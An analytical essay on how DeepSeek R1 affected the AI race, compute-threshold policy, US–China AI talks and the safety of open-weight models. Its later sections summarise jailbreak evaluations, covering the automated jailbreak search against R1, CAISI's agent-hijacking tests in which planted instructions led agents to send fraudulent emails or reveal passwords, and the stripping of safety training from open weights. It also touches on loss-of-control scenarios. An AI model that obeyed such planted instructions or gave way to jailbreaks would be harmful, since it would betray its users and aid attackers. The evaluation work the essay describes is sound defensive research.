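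Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on the risks of AI, thinks a country could lose everything by winning the race to AGI. He called it a "suicide race" at a conference around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Ali Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*. He argued that nobody knows how to control AGI and that more limited AI tools can provide what people want, so the United States and China would both gain by preventing AGI. R1 changes this argument very little, because the argument does not depend on which country is ahead. Two months before R1, Tegmark had already compared losing control of AGI to walking off a cliff, as Davies (2024) reported in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*.

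Yoshua Bengio was more worried about R1's effect on competitors. He said companies were focused on winning the race instead of making sure they did not build something that "blows up in our face" (Clarke, 2025, *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*). He also said DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety" (The Sun, Malaysia, *International report warns against loss of control over AI*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios (2025) that racing makes AI harder to keep safe, that rules work only if most countries agree to them, and that such agreement was becoming harder to reach.

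Some early evidence supported Bengio's view. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and said the company would bring some releases forward. Mowshowitz took this to mean that OpenAI would go faster and take fewer precautions. But the race was well under way by then. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, the day after R1's release and almost a week before the market panic.

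Mowshowitz feared that America would repeat the "Missile Gap", the false belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles. He imagined the government rushing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to beat China, and even pressing companies to drop their safety work. He called a panicked race "the biggest danger of all", though he also worried that America would abandon its export controls, the danger Brundage had focused on. He took some comfort from Trump, who called R1 a wake-up call but also seemed pleased that someone had made AI cheaper.

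### Can limits on computing power still slow AI?

To slow AI down, governments need a way to decide which training runs to restrict. A common proposal is to count the arithmetic operations in a run, since the largest runs need big data centres that are hard to hide. Biden's executive order used this measure, requiring companies to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

Better methods gradually weaken such a limit. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls fourfold every year, the rate at which Amodei guessed that training costs fall. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take

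10²⁶ / 4² ≈ 6 × 10²⁴

in two years. A government that wanted to keep that ability out of reach would have to lower its limit to a sixteenth of the original. The real fall may be slower, because some of the savings come from cheaper chips, which do not reduce the number of operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms alone halve the requirement about every eight months, the figure Heim and Lin used. At that rate the ability would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations after two years.

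V3 was already far below Biden's threshold. A commenter on *The Game Board has been Flipped* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that V3 got comparable results with a fifteenth as many. That is about 5 × 10²⁴, or a twentieth of the threshold. The commenter suspected that some of the saving came from better data and would shrink in larger models. A limit on large training runs would also not cover the step from V3 to R1, which took far less compute than training V3.

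Mowshowitz still thought compute thresholds were useful. More computing power still produces a better model, so the best models would come from the biggest training runs.

His reply works if the aim is to slow progress, but not if the aim is to keep a particular ability scarce. At the fourfold annual rate, a company that stayed at 10²⁶ operations for two years could still train a model that would have taken 16 times as many operations at the start. If the company had also quadrupled the size of its runs each year, the gain would have been 256-fold. The limit removes most of the growth, but a pause meant to last for years would also need a limit that falls over time or some restriction on research into better methods.

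### Should the plan change?

Mowshowitz said his short-term plan was almost the same as before R1. He wanted the government to know more about the largest companies and their training runs. He also wanted better security against theft, cooperation between companies and the American and British AI safety institutes, early work towards an agreement with China, and much more alignment research.

He argued that R1 changed how urgent the problem was but not where AI was heading, which he had already taken into account. He favoured mild measures that he thought governments might adopt, and the most important of them, gathering information, was useful either way. He saw R1 as a reason to do more, because dangerous abilities might now require less computing power, but he didn't think the Trump administration would do more until the evidence was clearer. He didn't want to do less either, because he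 thought that failing to steer AI would probably kill everyone.

This is a reasonable account of what was politically possible, but it doesn't show that the plan would be enough. A government learns less from watching the largest training runs if smaller runs can produce dangerous models. Mowshowitz knew that his conclusion was convenient, and at this point he warned against people who say "now more than ever". Many people were saying such things, including Brundage, who wrote that export controls were "more important than ever", and Altman, who said much the same about computing power.

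*The Game Board has been Flipped* proposed larger changes. It made "a small update against" limiting computing power as a means of control, because export controls might not have time to work and China might already have enough chips to build AGI. It rated an international agreement as much more important but was unsure whether one had become more likely. It suggested that Trump might be able to make a deal with China that a Democrat could not, as Nixon had. The essay recommended working less on European regulation and strict national laws, doing more to persuade Republicans and the general public, and taking jobs inside the leading AI companies.

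A commenter argued that R1 would slow AI down without any policy, because investors have less reason to fund new products if rivals can copy them and give them away. Others replied that cheaper AI would create more demand. Spending on AI has kept rising since, so the replies have held up better.

### Would China take part?

The safety commitments that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed in December 2024 were a small sign that China might cooperate. Mowshowitz thought they showed that coordination was possible if someone in Washington reached out to China. Singer noted that only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed the similar pledges in Seoul, but he saw a precedent in 2023, when China launched its own AI governance initiative two weeks before signing a British-led declaration on AI safety. The industry alliance behind the Chinese commitments had also drafted earlier pledges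 that led to binding rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms.

Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul pledges at the Paris summit. But the summit's programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety plans by then, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

The campaign for a halt continued outside government. In October 2025 several Nobel laureates and celebrities backed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Like most proposed pauses, the ban would not apply to America alone. Tegmark explained the supporters' concerns in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025).

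The US and Chinese governments began to act in September 2026, holding talks on AI while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Trump and Xi then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's statement still called it AI, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

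The US and Chinese governments planned a further exchange by November, which was more than they had managed before R1. Singer had noted in January 2025 that they agreed on little about advanced AI, apart from Biden and Xi's agreement that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Some pause advocates think China is more willing than America to slow AI development. The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* says Xi has expressed some concern about AI risks, though not very strongly. The dialogue also quotes David Krueger, a speaker at protests for a pause, who says he concentrates on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. Both have a cause to promote, and showing interest in regulation is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to a halt.

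Mowshowitz thought in January 2025 that cooperation with China was necessary but not very achievable. The September agreement gives the two governments a place to discuss the subjects on Brundage's list. It is unclear whether China's progress since R1 helped bring about the agreement. Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel limits the training of more capable models.

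## Did R1 show that safeguards on open-weight models are fragile?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch how people use it, and ban those who misuse it. DeepSeek gave up most of this control over R1 when it let people download the weights. Mowshowitz thought that open weights were unsafe and that "nothing can fix this".

### How releasing one model can release another

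Mowshowitz pointed out that developers can't recall open weights and that anyone who has them can remove the model's safety training, a task he called "trivial". R1 led him to add that turning a base model into a reasoning model had become cheap. Based on the estimate that turning V3 into R1 cost $2 million to $3 million, he guessed that doing the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $4 million to $6 million, or perhaps twice that, which many different groups could afford. A developer who releases a base model therefore also releases, in effect, a reasoning model with no safeguards.

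If this is right, a developer who wants to show that a base model is safe to release would have to test both the model as it stands and what other people could turn it into.

Mowshowitz expected some people to use such models for scams, cyberattacks or terrorism, and others to tell a model to improve itself or take over the world. He also feared that, with models far more capable than R1, people who gave their AIs more freedom would outcompete people who didn't, even if nobody meant harm. Everyone would then feel pressure to hand over more decisions until humans had little control left.

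DeepSeek's own later figure for the step was far lower still, but a group trying to repeat the step also has to know how. The commentator 1a3orn noticed that the R1 paper gives almost no detail about the problems and marking programs DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning. A group without that knowledge could instead distil an existing reasoning model.

### What Sky-T1 showed

Mowshowitz's other evidence was Sky-T1, a reasoning model that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained for less than $450. He mistakenly wrote that the team had used DeepSeek's techniques and had started from QwQ, an Alibaba reasoning model. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) appeared on 15 January, five days before R1 came out. The team, NovaSky, started from a non-reasoning Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and used QwQ only to write the training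 examples.

In NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, QwQ worked through problems in mathematics, coding and science, and the team threw away its wrong answers. An OpenAI model then rewrote the rest in a tidier format. This produced about 17,000 examples, and training on them took 19 hours on eight H100 chips.

| Test | Qwen before training | Sky-T1 | QwQ | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
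| LiveCodeBench, hard problems (coding) | 9.8% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 45.5% | 56.8% | 52.5% | 75.2% |

The correction about the starting model helps Mowshowitz's argument, because NovaSky gave an ordinary model most of QwQ's ability at mathematics rather than adjusting QwQ, which could already reason. However, the $450 doesn't include the cost of building QwQ, so Sky-T1 shows only that reasoning is cheap to copy. The starting model also has to be good enough. NovaSky saw only modest gains in models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, which often repeated themselves.

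QwQ was already free to download, so people could copy a model this way before R1. R1 gave them a much better model to copy, as DeepSeek had shown when its own distilled Qwen model, the same size as QwQ, scored 72.6% on AIME.

### Was proliferation now guaranteed?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought R1 showed that safeguards on open-weight models are fragile. In his newsletter, *Import AI 397*, he argued that the most overlooked part of the R1 paper was its demonstration that training on 800,000 examples could turn other companies' models into reasoning models. Anyone who wanted to control AI would therefore have to control chips and electricity, and stop chains of thought from leaking from the websites that run reasoning models. OpenAI had made copying o1 harder by hiding its chain of thought. But anyone could now run R1 and collect as many examples as they liked, so Clark judged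 that these controls "have become moot" and called the change a "one-way ratchet".

His conclusion is sound for abilities up to about R1's level. It is weaker beyond that, because Sky-T1 only roughly matched QwQ, and a company with a better model can still keep its reasoning secret. Clark answered that DeepSeek had also published its reinforcement learning method, which lets a developer produce new examples without a better model to copy.

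Later releases support Mowshowitz's view on the number of capable developers. By June 2026 at least seven Chinese developers were making formidable open-weight systems, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks that Chinese AI poses to American national security. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) describes how one of them, Z.ai, substantially improved its GLM-5.2 model by training it further without changing its design. This fits Mowshowitz's view that a released model can be used to build a stronger one. But Z.ai was working on its own model with its own staff and data, and an outsider might have gained less.

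Some governments may now agree with Clark about hacking. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep these hacking abilities from malicious users.

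### How reliably did R1 refuse?

Critics of R1 often conflated two claims. The first was that R1 refused harmful requests less reliably than its rivals, which DeepSeek could fix in a later model. The second was that no safeguard on an open-weight model can last, which would apply even to a model that refused every harmful request.

The best-known evidence about R1's refusals came from the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in January 2025. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of 400 harmful tasks that includes cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak, a wording that gets around a model's refusals. It succeeded against R1 all 50 times, and the assessment cost less than $50.

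The same attack succeeded 26% of the time against o1 and 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But Futurism reported that it also succeeded 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1. The test used only 50 requests, so Llama refused two more than R1. Readers of Cisco's post pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model, hadn't done much better.

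Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged R1's safety, but the comparison with other models gives this little support. Meta used far more computing power to train Llama and got almost the same result, while o1, another reasoning model, resisted attacks best. One reader offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into training R1 to refuse harmful requests.

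The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a larger evaluation in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, and planted malicious instructions to divert them. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow those instructions. In the simulation, some sent fraudulent emails or gave away passwords.

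The White House had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to announce that "American AI dominates". Even so, the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for presentation to explain. One of the four American models was OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights. If the 8% includes gpt-oss, the gap had more to do with DeepSeek's training than with openness.

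### Can a safeguard survive release?

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model appeared to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. It refused most requests that stated a malicious hacking purpose, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tests of whether it would help build working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did.

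The safety nonprofit SaferAI got a worse result. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The wording of the tasks may explain some of the difference, since GLM-5.2 mostly refused CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests.

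CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. It treated its results as a minimum estimate of how easily the model can be misused. It didn't test copies with the refusals removed, so it didn't measure how much harm those copies could do.

A developer could try to build a more lasting safeguard by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. If a model was never trained on text about making a pathogen, removing its refusals would give users less dangerous information. Extra reasoning training would not supply the missing facts either, though a model that reasons well might work some of them out. But anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing material or include it in a prompt, so filtering would do most to stop people who couldn't find or understand the material themselves. Filtering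 is also harder to apply to hacking, because the skills needed to attack software overlap so much with those needed to write and repair it.

Besides refusals, a company that releases a model's weights loses the ability to monitor everyone who uses it. In early 2025, Google reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model, mostly as a research assistant. Their attempts to use public jailbreaks failed, and Google closed accounts linked to misuse. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its newsletter that nobody can track or stop misuse of a model like R1 in this way.

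The developer still has full control before release. Baptista and Chen reported that in August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to assess its security and strengthen its safeguards. It planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. An analyst told them he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese company had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights. Two weeks is enough time for some tests, but a delay doesn't solve the problem of what people can do with the weights after release.

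### What the law could still do

In January 2025, Mowshowitz did not want governments to restrict models like R1, but he considered what would happen if they later needed to. A commentator called Gabriel argued that almost all individuals, companies, research laboratories and cloud providers would stop hosting a model with 70 billion parameters if doing so became illegal. Gabriel thought the effect would be huge even if only the United States and the European Union passed such a law.

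Mowshowitz agreed that the effect would be large. The law would turn something easy into something annoying and risky, and many uses would disappear or change. It wouldn't stop determined people or a very capable AI that ignored the law. Governments could go further and treat running a banned model like terrorism, but he warned that people would strongly dislike the methods this would require.

A ban like this would probably be most effective against casual misuse, such as scams by people who want an easy tool, and least effective against terrorist groups, which already break much more serious laws. It would also take the model away from its many harmless users.

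*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in how the European Union's AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models deal with open weights.

### Was R1 dangerous enough to matter?

Mowshowitz conceded that R1 was too weak to cause the harms he feared most, and called this weakness the "only known defense". He thought R1 raised the risk of a catastrophe, but that society would probably cope. Tests by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, found that R1 had some offensive hacking ability, though this is far from being able to carry out a serious attack unaided.

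The same reply was still partly true of open models in mid-2026. American and British government testers gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software. It never ran arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But CAISI found that Kimi K3 was better at these tasks than GLM-5.2, released only the month before.

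By October 2026 the reply was harder to defend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

Supporters of open models also argue that defenders can use them. Mowshowitz called this the "good guy with an AI" theory and objected that defenders would need to stay well ahead indefinitely, and that some attacks may be easier to carry out than to prevent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks that while closed models are ahead, defenders can use them to prepare before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. That advantage comes from the closed models' lead. The Firefox result also shows that a defender's fix can help an attacker when users are slow to receive it.

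The argument that open weights help outside research is stronger. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) noted that they let people adapt models and collaborate more easily. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers without going through Z.ai, and NovaSky released its data and code as well as its weights so that others could check and improve its work. But researchers who find a flaw still need the developer to fix it in the next model, and they can't repair the copies already in use.

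### The gap in late 2026

The time defenders have to prepare depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026.

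The gap looks larger on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. It also found that the gap had been smallest around the time of R1. DeepSeek's V4 Pro appeared about two months behind the best American models on the tests DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind in CAISI (2026), which included private tests.

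Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, and AISI had estimated four to seven months that summer. Defenders therefore have several months longer to prepare than Raschka's general figure suggests, but still less than a year.

DeepSeek's safeguards remain easy to defeat. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested V4 Pro on requests about terrorism, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, but with jailbreaks it complied with 98% to 100% of requests in every area, and its answers remained almost as capable as usual. One of the jailbreaks had circulated publicly for an earlier DeepSeek model and still worked unchanged, so outside scrutiny had not led the company to fix the flaw. The researchers used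 DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could still block these attacks, but it cannot update the copies that people have downloaded.
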